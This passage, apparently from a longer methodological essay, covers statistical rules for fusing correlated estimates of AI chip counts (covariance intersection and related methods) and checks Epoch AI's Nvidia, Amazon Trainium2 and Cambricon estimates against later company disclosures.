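The total is now less certain than it was in A alone, because the method uses a single ω for both unknowns. A's total is the better estimate for someone who cares only about the number of chips. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) gives a more extreme example, in which adding a measurement of one unknown increases the stated variance of another that it didn't measure. Similarly, adding an analyst's Hopper count could widen the range for Blackwells.

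Someone who cares about computing capacity can choose ω to minimize the uncertainty in capacity. The best weight is 0.75, which reduces the uncertainty to 237,000 H100-equivalents, 17 percent less than with A alone. Capacity is also a single number, but it depends on both the total and the mix of generations, so B adds information. An analyst should therefore combine the estimates while the generations are still separate, because the rule would choose A alone if each estimate had already been reduced to one capacity figure.

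Pairs of chip estimates that complement each other this well are probably rare, because most analysts know more about totals than about the mix. Partial estimates are more common. One analyst might count all of Nvidia's chips and another only its Blackwells. *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie, 2025) proves that, among rules that use weighted sums of the estimates, covariance intersection still gives the tightest possible guarantee when two estimates cover different unknowns.

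*Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, by Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, points out that there may be better rules than covariance intersection for combining three or more estimates. An analyst who uses covariance intersection should choose all the weights at once. In a three-estimate example from Forsling and colleagues, the variances of the combined estimate add up to 7.9 when the weights are chosen together, but to 8.4 when the first two estimates are combined before the third is added.

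### Using the part of the error that is independent

Analysts often know something about the correlation. Split covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann also proposed, divides each estimate's variance into a part S that may be correlated with the other estimate's error and a part O that is known to be independent. It inflates only the first part:

1/V = 1 ÷ (S_A/ω + O_A) + 1 ÷ (S_B/(1 − ω) + O_B)

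Suppose two chip counts are each uncertain by 20 percent, and half of each variance comes from the analyst's own independent work on revenue. In squared percentages, the possibly shared variance S and the independent variance O are both 200. At ω = ½, each estimate's variance becomes 600 and the combined variance is 300, so the split rule gives an uncertainty of 17 percent. Ordinary covariance intersection would give 20 percent, and assuming full independence would give 14 percent. With five such counts, the split rule gives 15.5 percent. Additional estimates of a single number can therefore reduce the uncertainty under the split rule, but not under the ordinary rule.

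Sharma, Tharmarasa and Kirubarajan (2024), in *Harmonic Mean Density Fusion in Distributed Tracking*, object that the independent parts of the errors are "impossible to identify" in practice. That may be true of radar tracks, but chip analysts sometimes document their inputs. If five analysts take a price from the same article and each estimate revenue separately, it is fairly clear that the price error is shared and the revenue errors are independent. The division isn't clear when a bank publishes a wafer count without a method.

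In that case an analyst may still be able to defend an upper limit on the correlation. Forsling and colleagues describe a version of the rule that uses such a limit. If two counts are each uncertain by 20 percent and their correlation is at most 0.3, their average is uncertain by at most 16 percent. Because the weights here can't be negative, setting the limit too high only makes the range wider than necessary.

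The size of a shared error can also be known. For instance, two counts that use the same published price range have the same price error, and the range gives its likely size. Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2025) extend the split rule in *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* to include such known correlations alongside the independent and unknown parts. They prove that, for two estimates, no other linear rule gives a tighter guarantee from the same information.

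### Inverse covariance intersection

Noack, Sijs and colleagues proposed inverse covariance intersection in 2017 for estimates that contain some of the same information, when nobody knows how much. Two analysts might both start from the same set of server prices, for example, and then each add evidence of their own. The rule adds the estimates' precisions, meaning the reciprocals of their variances, and subtracts an upper limit on the precision that they could have in common:

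1/V = 1/V_A + 1/V_B − 1 ÷ (ωV_A + (1 − ω)V_B)

In the example with two chip generations, this gives a variance of 1.1 for both the total and the difference, much closer to the 0.9 for independent estimates than to the 1.8 from covariance intersection. For a single number, however, the rule again keeps only the more precise estimate.

The guarantee of inverse covariance intersection is also more fragile. Ajgl and Straka (2024) explain in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* that it can fail if the inputs come with upper bounds on their errors instead of the exact errors, or if the same estimate is used twice. Epoch AI deliberately widened its price range for the B200, and many other published ranges probably include some padding. Padding does not break the guarantee of ordinary covariance intersection, so that method suits chip estimates better.

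Ajgl and Straka also studied errors that consist of a common part of unknown size plus an independent part for each estimate. Two analysts who use the same doubtful price are in a similar situation. They found that knowing the errors have this structure doesn't improve the best guarantee, because the common part could make up A's entire error, in which case B would add nothing. To do better, the analyst needs a limit on the size of the common part.

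### Estimates that contradict each other

None of these rules accounts for how far apart the estimates are. Suppose source A estimates a company's stock at 400,000 chips and source B estimates it at 800,000, each give or take 40,000. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives 600,000, give or take 40,000, which neither source supports. At least one source must have understated its error, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

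Bochardt and Uhlmann (2010), in *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing*, describe a rule for this case called covariance union. It assumes only that one of the estimates is consistent, without specifying which. It then looks for a central value c with the smallest variance V that satisfies both conditions:

V ≥ V_A + (c − A)²

V ≥ V_B + (c − B)²

In the example, c is 600,000 and the variance is 40,000² + 200,000², so the standard deviation is about 204,000 chips. This is about five times the standard deviation that either source reports, but it covers both possibilities. Covariance intersection can then combine the result with a third estimate.

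To decide whether two estimates contradict each other, Bochardt and Uhlmann suggest dividing the squared gap between them by the sum of their variances. This ratio averages 1 for independent, well-calibrated estimates, and here it is 50. The analyst has to choose the threshold above which estimates count as contradictory. It also helps to check first that both estimates measure the same quantity, since some estimates of Huawei's output apparently did not.

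### Bounds for sums and percentiles

Adding two quantities with an unknown correlation is simpler than combining two estimates of the same quantity. Bochardt and Uhlmann give V_A/ω + V_B/(1 − ω) as a safe variance for the sum. With the ω that minimizes this variance, the standard deviation of the sum is the two standard deviations added together, as it would be if the correlation were 1.

A limit on the variance doesn't by itself give a 90% interval, because the percentiles also depend on the shape of the distribution and on how often extreme values occur together. The simplest limits for percentiles are the Fréchet bounds. If two counts each have a 5% chance of exceeding some value, the chance that both do is between 0% and 5%, and the chance that at least one does is between 5% and 10%.

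In 1981 G. D. Makarov published the exact limits for the sum of two uncertain quantities when their distributions are known but the dependence between them is unknown. Suppose two companies each hold about 1 million chips, and each count follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100,000.

| Dependence between the two errors | 90% interval for the sum |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1.77–2.23 million |
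| Correlation of 1 | 1.67–2.33 million |
| Any dependence (Makarov) | 1.61–2.39 million |

The top of Makarov's range is higher than the result for a correlation of 1 because it comes from a contrived pattern. Whenever one count is in its highest 5 percent, so is the other, but within that 5 percent the highest values of one coincide with the lowest of the other. All of the sums in the top 5 percent then exceed 2.39 million. A shared price error would instead move both counts up or down together, so a correlation of 1 is cautious enough for most chip totals.

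The extra width stays modest even for longer sums. In the earlier example of eight quarters with 100,000 chips each, uncertain by 20 percent, full correlation gave a range of 537,000 to 1,063,000. If the errors are normal, no dependence between them can push the ends beyond about 470,000 and 1,130,000. This is because the average of the highest 5 percent of totals can't exceed the sum of the averages of each quarter's highest 5 percent.

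Makarov's limits still require a distribution for each input. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson et al., 2003) describes a method that also works when the distribution is uncertain. A probability box is a pair of curves giving lower and upper limits on the chance that the quantity is below each value. In the earlier example of a company with $12 billion of revenue, suppose the analyst knows only that the price per chip is between $20,000 and $40,000. The box for the count then contains every distribution between 300,000 and 600,000 chips, and the sum of two such counts can only be narrowed to between 600,000 and 1.2 million. These boxes become very wide after a few calculations, so they are more useful for testing whether a conclusion depends on assumptions than for producing a headline range.

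### When the guarantee fails

The proof of covariance intersection assumes that each input's squared error averages no more than its stated variance. If an input's stated variance is too small, the result's can be too. The problem is worse when the quantity being estimated is a single number, because the rule then gives all the weight to the estimate with the smallest stated error. Epoch AI's range for CoreWeave's fleet extended only 3 percent either way because the model held several doubtful inputs fixed. If a second analyst had published a more realistic range of 10 percent either way, the rule would have discarded that estimate and kept Epoch's.

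A hidden bias also makes the combined uncertainty too small. Suppose two analysts both use a price that is 15 percent too high and state an uncertainty of 5 percent. Covariance intersection allows for any correlation between their errors, but it still gives an uncertainty of 5 percent, because the stated uncertainties don't include the price error. An analyst who suspects a bias can include its possible size in the stated variance, and the proof then holds.

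Engineers have a better basis for their stated errors than chip analysts do. Bochardt and Uhlmann explain that engineers can test a sensor on objects at known positions, and that they usually overstate the errors on purpose to allow for flaws in the model. Chip analysts have only a few company disclosures to test their estimates against, and many of their ranges come from judgement. They could still overstate their errors too. If every analyst has understated the standard deviation by at most a factor of 1.5, multiplying every stated standard deviation by 1.5 restores the guarantee and makes the final range 1.5 times as wide.

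### Does the rule waste information?

Critics of covariance intersection usually say its ranges are too wide. Forsling and colleagues call it overly conservative when something is known about the correlations, and Sharma and colleagues warn that its caution might make estimates converge more slowly on the truth. Tracking tests by Forsling (2023) give the critics some support. Treating the estimates as independent gave the most accurate positions, but it clearly understated their uncertainty, while covariance intersection did not.

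For chip counts, the stated uncertainty matters at least as much as the central figure. In the example with two generations, both methods give the same central figures and differ only in their ranges. Graf attributes this difference to not knowing the correlation. If nobody has evidence that two sources are independent, the narrower range was never justified, so the rule loses no real precision by giving a wider one. This argument works well when two figures come from anonymous insiders or from banks that don't explain their methods.

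Covariance intersection can waste information when an analyst knows something about the sources, as it does with Epoch's two largely separate estimates of smuggled chips. If their correlation is at most 0.3, the best combination of their logarithms gives an estimate of about 600,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 240,000 to 1.5 million. Covariance intersection would discard the resale estimate and put the low end at 180,000. The analyst would do better to argue for a limit on the correlation and publish the reasons.

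## Writing the shared sources into the model

An analyst can justify a particular correlation between two estimates' errors by modeling the errors in their sources. Each source gets an unknown error of its own, which carries over to every estimate that uses the source. The analyst can then calculate the correlation instead of guessing it.

### One unknown error for each source

Suppose several analysts estimate how many chips Nvidia sold in a year. They all rely on vendor guidance, most of them take prices or wafer counts from a research firm, and each applies a method of their own. On a logarithmic scale, each estimate is:

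ln(estimate) = ln(true number) + v + f + m

The error from vendor guidance, v, is the same in every estimate. The firm's error, f, is the same in every estimate that uses that firm. The remaining error, m, is specific to one estimate. All three are measured by their effect on the count, so a price that is 5 percent too high produces an error of about −5 percent in the count. If a source affects only half of a count, the analyst halves its error.

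The errors in two estimates are correlated only through the terms they share. If both errors have the same total variance, their correlation is again the shared variance divided by that total.

Suppose the vendor-guidance error is 8 percent, each firm's error is about 9 percent and each estimate's own error is 16 percent. The variances are 64, 80 and 256, which add up to 400, so each estimate is uncertain by 20 percent.

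| What two estimates share | Shared variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor guidance and the same research firm | 144 | 0.36 |
| Vendor guidance only | 64 | 0.16 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

If forty prices come from five sources, this model needs the sizes of the five source errors and of the prices' own errors, and a list of which price uses which source. Specifying the correlations directly would take 780 separate numbers. The correlations the model produces are always consistent with one another, because they come from a set of errors that could occur.

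The model becomes Bayesian when the analyst gives every unknown a starting distribution, called a prior, and updates it as data arrive. It is hierarchical if the sizes of the errors are also unknown and have a distribution of their own. For example, if three research firms have typically been off by 10 percent, a fourth firm with no record starts with an expected error of about that size. *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, by Hartley and French, outlines a Bayesian framework for the similar problem of calibrating and combining experts' judgements.

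### What a fourth estimate adds

Take three estimates that share both the vendor guidance and the research firm. Each is uncertain by 20 percent, made up of a 12 percent shared error and a 16 percent own error. Averaging reduces only the second part:

√(12² + 16²/3) ≈ 15.1%

Someone who assumed independence would calculate 20 ÷ √3, or 11.5 percent.

A fourth estimate from the same sources would lower the uncertainty to 14.4 percent. A fourth estimate that is just as uncertain but uses different sources would instead lower it to 12.1 percent, if the analyst gives that estimate a weight of 0.36 and each of the others 0.21. Adding more estimates from the original sources, however many, could not lower the uncertainty below 12 percent.

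Even with an uncertainty of 47 percent, the estimate from new sources would help as much as a fourth estimate from the old sources.

### Learning about a source from one disclosure

A guessed correlation affects only the width of the range, but a model of the sources also lets an analyst use what they learn about one chip to adjust estimates for another. Suppose the three estimates average 1 million chips, and the company then discloses that it sold exactly 1.2 million. On the logarithmic scale, the average was 18 percent too low. The shared error accounts for 144 of the average's variance of 229, or 63 percent, so the best guess is that the shared sources were 11 percent too low, give or take 7 percentage points.

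The count for any other chip should now rise by about 12 percent if it relies on the same sources in the same way, even though nobody has disclosed anything about that chip. The uncertainty in that count falls from 20 to about 18 percent.

Epoch AI made a less formal adjustment of this kind to its Nvidia model. When it fixed a bug that had made its prices too high, its count of H100s and H200s apparently exceeded the number Nvidia had disclosed. Epoch then raised its price assumptions slightly, which hardly changed its estimate of cumulative sales. The adjustment was reasonable, but any error in Nvidia's figure now also affects Epoch's count. If Nvidia's chief executive was rounding to the nearest million when he said 4 million, that error could be as large as 12 percent. A model of the sources should include this error, and the match with Nvidia's number no longer counts as separate confirmation.

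### Where the sizes of the errors can come from

Some error sizes can be calculated from published ranges. Epoch AI's 90% ranges for TSMC's wafer prices are $17,000 to $22,000 at 3 nanometres and $16,000 to $19,000 at 5 nanometres, which correspond to errors of about 8 and 5 percent. Epoch estimates global wafer counts by dividing both TSMC counts by the company's share of global capacity, which it puts at 85 to 95 percent. If we treat that as another 90% range, it gives a shared error of about 3 percent.

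If the two price errors are independent, the errors in the world totals for the two kinds of wafer have a correlation of about 0.2. If the same analysts supplied both prices and misjudged them in the same direction, the correlation could be close to 1. The published ranges show how large the errors are, but not which ones are shared.

Repeated comparisons with another estimate can help separate a firm's general error from its errors about particular chips. Epoch AI compared its prices for Google's TPUs with those of a semiconductor research firm.

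| Chip | Epoch's median price | Research firm's price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | $2,700 | $3,000 | +11% |
| TPU v5p | $6,000 | $6,000 | 0% |
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | $4,000 | −2% |
| TPU v7 | $12,000 | $8,000 | −33% |

A single constant error for the firm would fit these figures badly. The firm agreed closely with Epoch on two chips and fairly well on a third, but its estimate for the newest, the v7, was far below Epoch's. Two other sources put the v7 at $12,000 and $13,000, so the firm was probably wrong about that chip in particular. The comparison would not reveal any error the firm and Epoch share, such as a wrong memory price both took from the same report.

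The best evidence for the size of a source's error is how its past estimates compared with figures that companies later disclosed, which the next section covers. Where there is no such record, the analyst has to judge the size of the error and should say so.

### Separating common from private error in analysts' forecasts

Accounting researchers have a much longer record to work with, because companies announce earnings every quarter and analysts forecast them. *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment* (Barron, Kim and colleagues, 1998) shows how to use that record to separate the error analysts share from the error each makes alone.

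Their method needs three quantities: the number of analysts N, the variance of the forecasts around their own mean D, and the squared error of the mean forecast SE. The forecasts differ from one another only because of private errors, so D measures the private part. The mean contains all of the common error, with variance C, and whatever private error is left after averaging:

SE = C + D/N

An individual forecast contains both parts in full, so its variance V is C + D. Solving for the correlation between two analysts' errors gives:

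ρ = C/V = (SE − D/N) ÷ ((1 − 1/N)D + SE)

In the example of three chip estimates, D is 16² = 256 and SE is about 229. The formula gives a common variance of 229 − 85 = 144 and a correlation of 144 ÷ 400 = 0.36, which match the values assumed in the example.

Barron and colleagues cite a finding by D. Byard that private information accounted for 20 percent of the precision of analysts' information a year before annual earnings announcements, and 56 percent immediately before them. If all the analysts' private information is equally precise, the correlation between their errors is one minus that share, or 0.80 a year ahead and 0.44 just before the announcement. The same pattern seems plausible for chip counts, because a bank that forecasts next year's packaging output has little to go on except what TSMC and Nvidia have told everyone.

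The formula has several weaknesses:

- It assumes that forecasts are right on average. If all the analysts are too optimistic, their bias looks like common error. That is a problem for a study of what analysts know, but less of one for a chip count, where a shared bias is exactly what the analyst wants the range to cover.
- It assumes that information common to any two analysts is common to all of them. Chip analysts break this assumption whenever only some of them use a particular research firm. The formula then gives the average correlation, without showing which pairs are close.
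- Analysts may copy one another, and Barron and colleagues leave open how much that distorts the results.
- D and SE are long-run averages, so researchers have to pool many forecasts and outcomes.

Jiang and Chen's *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information* later questioned the assumption that analysts weigh their information efficiently. It found that analysts on average put too much weight on their private information, especially when their forecast is more favourable than the consensus. This overweighting undermines attempts to infer the quality of the private information, but it matters less for the correlation because the equations for V and SE hold for any unbiased errors.

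Another difficulty is that SE can be calculated only after the outcome is known. In *A New Measure of Earnings Forecast Uncertainty* (2012), Xuguang Sheng and Maya Thevenot propose getting round this by predicting the variance of the mean forecast's error from past errors and adding the current disagreement among analysts. Their approach needs a long series of past errors, which chip analysts don't have.

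### How often experts' errors are correlated

Risk analysts have tested experts on many subjects outside finance. The best-known collection of these studies is at Delft University of Technology. In each study, experts give ranges for the unknown quantities of interest and for "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Their errors on the seed questions show whether experts tend to be wrong together.

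Cooke and Kallen used data from this collection to test whether the experts' errors were independent. They rejected independence at the 5 percent level in about half the cases, which they thought was less than many people would have expected. But most of the rejections were in studies with many seed questions. In a study with few questions, a failure to reject independence may only mean that the test was too weak to detect a correlation.

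*An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) examined all 45 studies in the collection. Correlations between different experts were more common than correlations among one expert's own answers. Where experts' errors were correlated, models that included the correlation made better forecasts. This is the most direct evidence that modelling dependence improves estimates in practice, but half of the studies had ten seed questions or fewer, so each study's correlations are poorly measured.

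Modellers can also learn about dependence from the experts' answers themselves. Merrick, van Dorp and Singh did this with judgements about the safety of Washington State's ferries, using a Bayesian model that estimates which experts' answers move together. But answers alone can't reveal a mistake that every expert makes.

### Climate models that share code

Climate scientists have dozens of climate models and often use the spread of their projections as a measure of uncertainty. Many of these models have common ancestors. In *Climate model genealogy* (2013), Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman found that most models in the newest generation were strongly tied to their predecessors, and that some also shared ideas and code with models from other institutions. They could identify related versions by comparing the models' output statistically. They argued that this dependence makes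 the spread harder to interpret but "largely goes unnoticed".

Knutti and other colleagues published a weighting scheme in 2017 that takes account of both accuracy and dependence:

weight of model i ∝ exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) ÷ (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²))

Dᵢ is the distance between the model's output and past observations. Sᵢⱼ is the distance between its output and that of another model j, and the sum runs over all the other models. If two models are identical, the distance between them is zero, so the divisor is 2 and each gets half the weight it would get alone. The researchers choose σ_D and σ_S, which set how quickly the penalties fade.

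In 2020, Lukas Brunner and colleagues applied a scheme of this kind to 33 models. For a pathway with very high emissions, it lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1 to 3.7 °C. Most of that change came from the accuracy part, because several of the fastest-warming models match past trends poorly.

Chip analysts shouldn't copy the dependence part directly. It penalises models for having similar output, and two chip counts can be similar because both are right. A climate model produces temperature and rainfall maps detailed enough to reveal shared origins, but a bank may publish only one wafer count a year.

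In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (2023), Peter Kuma, Frida Bender and Aiden Jönsson reconstructed the ancestry of 167 climate models from the published literature instead of from model output. They sorted the models into 12 main families and proposed weights based on family and ancestry. Their method is closer to what a chip analyst can do with footnotes and methodology pages.

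Giving each family equal weight can overcorrect for shared sources, though. In the example with three related chip estimates and one from different sources, it leaves an uncertainty of 12.5 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for a plain average of all four and 12.1 percent for the best weights. This is because equal family weights treat the three related estimates almost as copies, although they still contain a good deal of separate work.

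### Too few outcomes, and a structure somebody chose

The most serious objection to modelling chip sources this way is that there are too few outcomes to fit the model. Suppose the true values are those of the three-estimate example and the analyst knows D exactly. With one disclosed outcome, the formula of Barron and colleagues has a 46 percent chance of giving an impossible, negative value for the common variance. With twenty independent outcomes, that chance drops below 1 percent, but the estimated correlation would still typically fall between 0.2 and 0.5, and no chip analyst has twenty comparable disclosures.

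Adding more estimates doesn't help measure a shared error, because the error leaves their spread unchanged. Without outcomes to compare the estimates with, the model's estimate of the shared error is whatever the analyst assumed at the start, even if Bayesian software produces a precise-looking result.

Modeling the shared error requires assuming its size. This is a valid objection, but it applies even more strongly to the usual alternative of treating the estimates as independent. That assumes the shared error is zero, which is one of the few values the evidence rules out for estimates that cite the same research firm.

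Deciding which errors to link in the model also takes judgement. SemiAnalysis supplies some of the evidence for Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia prices, the timing of Trainium sales and the number of Huawei chips. A single error term for SemiAnalysis would link all three, but there is little reason to expect a wrong H100 price to go with a wrong count of Huawei's Ascend chips. A separate error term for each figure seems more sensible, unless SemiAnalysis generally overestimates production. Other links don't appear in the citations. Epoch's split of TPU production among versions relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts, who may also talk to banks.

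Modeling only some of the shared errors can still improve the uncertainty estimate. In the three-estimate example, an analyst who included the vendor-guidance error but missed the research firm's error would calculate an uncertainty of 13.3 percent. That is below the correct 15.1 percent, but closer to it than the 11.5 percent from assuming independence.

### Publishing a range of correlations

When the evidence can't determine the correlation, the analyst can publish results for several values so that readers can see how much the correlation matters. The table gives these results for the three estimates, with a central figure of 1 million chips and lognormal errors. The last column is based on a hypothetical treaty limit of 1.3 million chips.

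| Correlation | Uncertainty of the average | 90% interval | Chance of more than 1.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5% | 0.83–1.21 million | 1% |
| 0.2 | 13.7% | 0.80–1.25 million | 3% |
| 0.36 | 15.1% | 0.78–1.28 million | 4% |
| 0.6 | 17.1% | 0.75–1.33 million | 6% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.72–1.39 million | 9% |

Someone who needs only a rough size for the stock can ignore the correlation, because every row gives about a million chips, with an error of at most about 40 percent. The correlation matters for checking the limit, because the chance of a breach is about eight times as high in the last row as in the first. If a decision would change between two plausible rows, the sources are worth investigating.

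The analyst should also mark which rows are plausible and explain why. When three estimates all cite the same firm, a correlation of zero is hard to defend, and so is a correlation of 1 if each analyst did separate work on revenue.

The assumed correlation matters less when one of the estimates uses different sources. In the earlier example, the combined uncertainty of the first three estimates ranges from 11.5 percent if they are independent of one another to 20 percent if they are fully correlated. Adding the fourth, independent estimate narrows that range to between 10 and 14 percent.

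Readers can test other structures only if they know where each input came from, so each input should have a tag giving its original source, the outlet that published it, the date, and whether it was a measurement, a forecast or a judgement. The model then automatically assigns the same error to inputs with the same original source, and anyone who disagrees can change the tags and rerun it.

A tag for unknown origin is also useful. Cambricon's annual report implies that it made about 25,000 of its main AI chips in 2024, and the company disclosed that 79.1 percent of its revenue came from its largest customer, which many people believe is ByteDance. Epoch AI treats a press estimate that ByteDance bought about 20,000 of the chips as additional support, because that is 80 percent of the total. But 79.1 percent of 25,000 is about 19,800, so a reporter could have calculated the figure from Cambricon's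 disclosures. With the origin tagged as unknown, an analyst would run the model once with the press estimate as separate evidence and once with it as a copy of Cambricon's numbers.

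## Checking past estimates against later company disclosures

Nvidia, Amazon and Cambricon have each disclosed chip counts since October 2025, which allows a direct check on earlier estimates. One estimate was nearly 80 percent too high, while others came within a few percent. Most of the close matches are weaker evidence than they look, because the estimators had already seen the disclosed count or because the estimate and the disclosure covered different things.

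### What a fair test needs

The estimator has to publish before the company discloses its figures. Someone who already knows those figures may adjust doubtful inputs until the result looks right, even without meaning to.

An estimate and the disclosure used to check it have to cover the same chips, places and dates, and count the chips at the same stage, such as production or sale. Cambricon made 127,673 units in 2025 but sold 117,436, so a perfect estimate of its production would look about 9 percent too high compared with its sales.

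Finally, the estimate needs a stated interval, because whether an error of 20 percent counts as a failure depends on whether the analyst claimed to be within 10 percent or within 50.

The table lists the comparisons discussed below. A positive error means that the estimate was too high.

| Quantity and estimator | Estimate | 90% interval | Disclosed | Error | Estimate came first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
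| Hopper chips to October 2025, Epoch | 4.3 million | None given | 4 million | +7.5% | No |
| Blackwell chips to October 2025, Epoch | 2.54 million | None given | 3 million | −15% | No |
| Both generations, Epoch | 6.84 million | None given | 7 million | −2% | No |
| Average Hopper price, Epoch's older estimate | $28,300 | $20,000–40,000 | $25,000 | +13% | Yes |
| Trainium2 chips, Epoch's first estimate | 2.5 million | None given | 1.4 million | +79% | Yes |
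| Trainium2 chips, Epoch's data-centre model | 1.9 million | 1.3–2.7 million | 1.4 million | +36% | Apparently not |
| Trainium2 chips, Morgan Stanley's 2025 forecast plus 2024 output | 1.38 million | None given | 1.4 million | −2% | Yes |
| Cambricon units sold in 2025, IDC | 116,000 | None given | 117,436 | −1% | Unclear |

Only the older Hopper price estimate came before the disclosure and included an interval. Even that estimate stopped in mid-2024, while the disclosure ran to October 2025.

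### Nvidia: dies or packages

At a conference in Washington in late October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwells, and 4 million Hoppers over that generation's "entire life" (transcript, *NVIDIA at GTC October*). Both figures left out China.

Huang's figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs counts each large logic die as a GPU, and each Blackwell package contains two. Most analysts, including Epoch AI, count the package as one chip, so his figure is equivalent to 3 million chips. His Hopper figure needs no conversion because a Hopper has only one such die.

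Nvidia's revenue confirms this reading. The company reported $11 billion of Blackwell sales in the quarter ending January 2025 and $111.0 billion of Compute revenue from all chips in the next three quarters. Even if all $122 billion had come from Blackwells, 6 million packages would have sold for only about $20,000 each, which is below the $33,000 bottom of Epoch's price range for the B200.

News reports often left out the distinction between dies and packages. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) gave the figure as 6 million "units", and a reader who took those for packages would think Epoch had missed more than half of all Blackwells. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) also mixes the two. It states that it counts dies, but it counts an NVL72 server rack as 72 GPUs, when the rack has 72 Blackwell packages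 and therefore 144 dies.

### How close Epoch's Nvidia model came

The model in Epoch AI's written methodology estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells through October 2025. The Hopper estimate is too high and the Blackwell estimate too low, and these errors nearly cancel, leaving the total only 2 percent below Nvidia's. The gap is larger in computing capacity because a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Epoch's total is 10.65 million H100-equivalents, 7 percent below Nvidia's 11.5 million.

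Epoch overestimated Hoppers and underestimated Blackwells, which suggests that it may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. An earlier section described this kind of error for parts of a known total. It can explain only about half of the Blackwell gap. The 300,000 extra Hoppers represent roughly $8.8 billion, which would buy about 220,000 Blackwells at Epoch's average price of $39,400. Epoch's Blackwell estimate would still be about 240,000 too low.

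The rest of the gap would close if Blackwell prices were 8 percent lower than Epoch estimated. This is plausible, because HSBC analysts put the price at $30,000 to $35,000 per Blackwell when Nvidia sells them in pairs with a processor. Epoch also suggests cheaper variants such as the B100 may have made up more of the sales than it assumed. In that case the chips missing from its estimate would be less powerful, and the gap in computing capacity would be smaller than 7 percent.

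The Hopper match is less reassuring once revenue and price are considered separately. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) reports that Nvidia put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, which works out at $25,000 per chip. Epoch's model has about $126 billion and $29,300. Its revenue is 26 percent higher than Nvidia's and its price 17 percent higher, so most of the difference disappears in the division:

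1.26 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 1.075

Epoch has tried to explain the missing $26 billion. Part of it could be L40 sales, which Epoch assumes were zero, but one analyst forecast only $2 billion to $3 billion of those for 2023. Some could be sales of servers or software. Huang may also have rounded $126 billion down to $100 billion, in which case the $25,000 price is wrong too.

### Using the disclosure to set the prices

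Epoch's Nvidia count was never a blind test, because Epoch first released it in January 2026, more than two months after Huang's speech.

The count became less independent three weeks later, when Epoch AI fixed the pricing bug described earlier and then raised its price assumptions because of Nvidia's Hopper figure.

The price evidence alone could have supported a much higher count. SemiAnalysis listed an average price of $24,000 for both the H100 and the H200 in 2024. Dividing Epoch's $126 billion by that price gives 5.25 million Hoppers, 31 percent more than Nvidia disclosed. Revenue from complete servers and the 2023 shortage were among the other reasons to use a higher price. Still, Epoch chose its prices partly because of Huang's number, so the remaining 7.5 percent error is weak evidence of how accurate the method would be without that number.

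Epoch adjusted its model for Hopper to match a known figure. It doesn't seem to have done the same with its Blackwell prices, and it chose not to resolve the Blackwell gap. The 15 percent error on Blackwell is therefore better evidence about the method than the 7.5 percent error on Hopper.

Calibrating estimates to a company's disclosure creates a new source of shared error. If several analysts adjust their assumed prices to fit Nvidia's figure of 4 million Hoppers, their counts will agree with each other and with Nvidia's. If the true number was 4.4 million, all their counts will be too low, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

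An older estimate avoids this problem. Using revenue through July 2024, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold about 3 million H100-equivalents since the start of 2022. That total isn't comparable with Huang's, because it includes A100s and chips for China and stops more than a year earlier. The price Epoch used, $20,000 to $40,000 per H100, is easier to check. Huang's figures imply $25,000, which falls within that range, though the range is wide.

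### Amazon: the clearest miss

Epoch's first estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips is the best test of a chip count, because it came a month before Amazon disclosed its own figure. In January 2026, Epoch estimated the total at 2.5 million. In its results on 5 February, Amazon described Trainium2 as "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". Epoch's estimate was 79 percent too high, and Epoch cut it to 1.4 million in March.

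The January estimate had no interval. Epoch's usual factor of 1.5 in either direction would have given a range of 1.7 to 3.8 million, which excludes the disclosed number. The range would have needed a factor of about 1.8 to include it. In the notes on its sales data, Epoch did warn readers that it had the most confidence in its Nvidia estimates and the least in its Amazon estimates, which relied on indirect evidence.

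The correction removed 1.1 million chips, or about 720,000 H100-equivalents. This was nearly 5 percent of the world total that Epoch published in January.

#### The data-centre model

Epoch's first estimate relied on Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic. Epoch's methodology now includes a simulation based on the same sites:

total Trainium2 = chips at two Rainier sites ÷ Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2 ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2

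Satellite images and company statements suggested about 714,000 chips at New Carlisle, Indiana, and 320,000 at Madison, Mississippi. Epoch assumed that Rainier held 70 to 85 percent of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60 to 90 percent of the total. The middle values give:

1,034,000 ÷ 0.775 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.78 million

The full simulation has a median of 1.9 million and a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's disclosed figure of 1.4 million falls within that interval, at about the 9th percentile of the simulated distribution. Epoch appears to have written up this model after the disclosure, so the match is weaker evidence for the model than a correct advance estimate would be.

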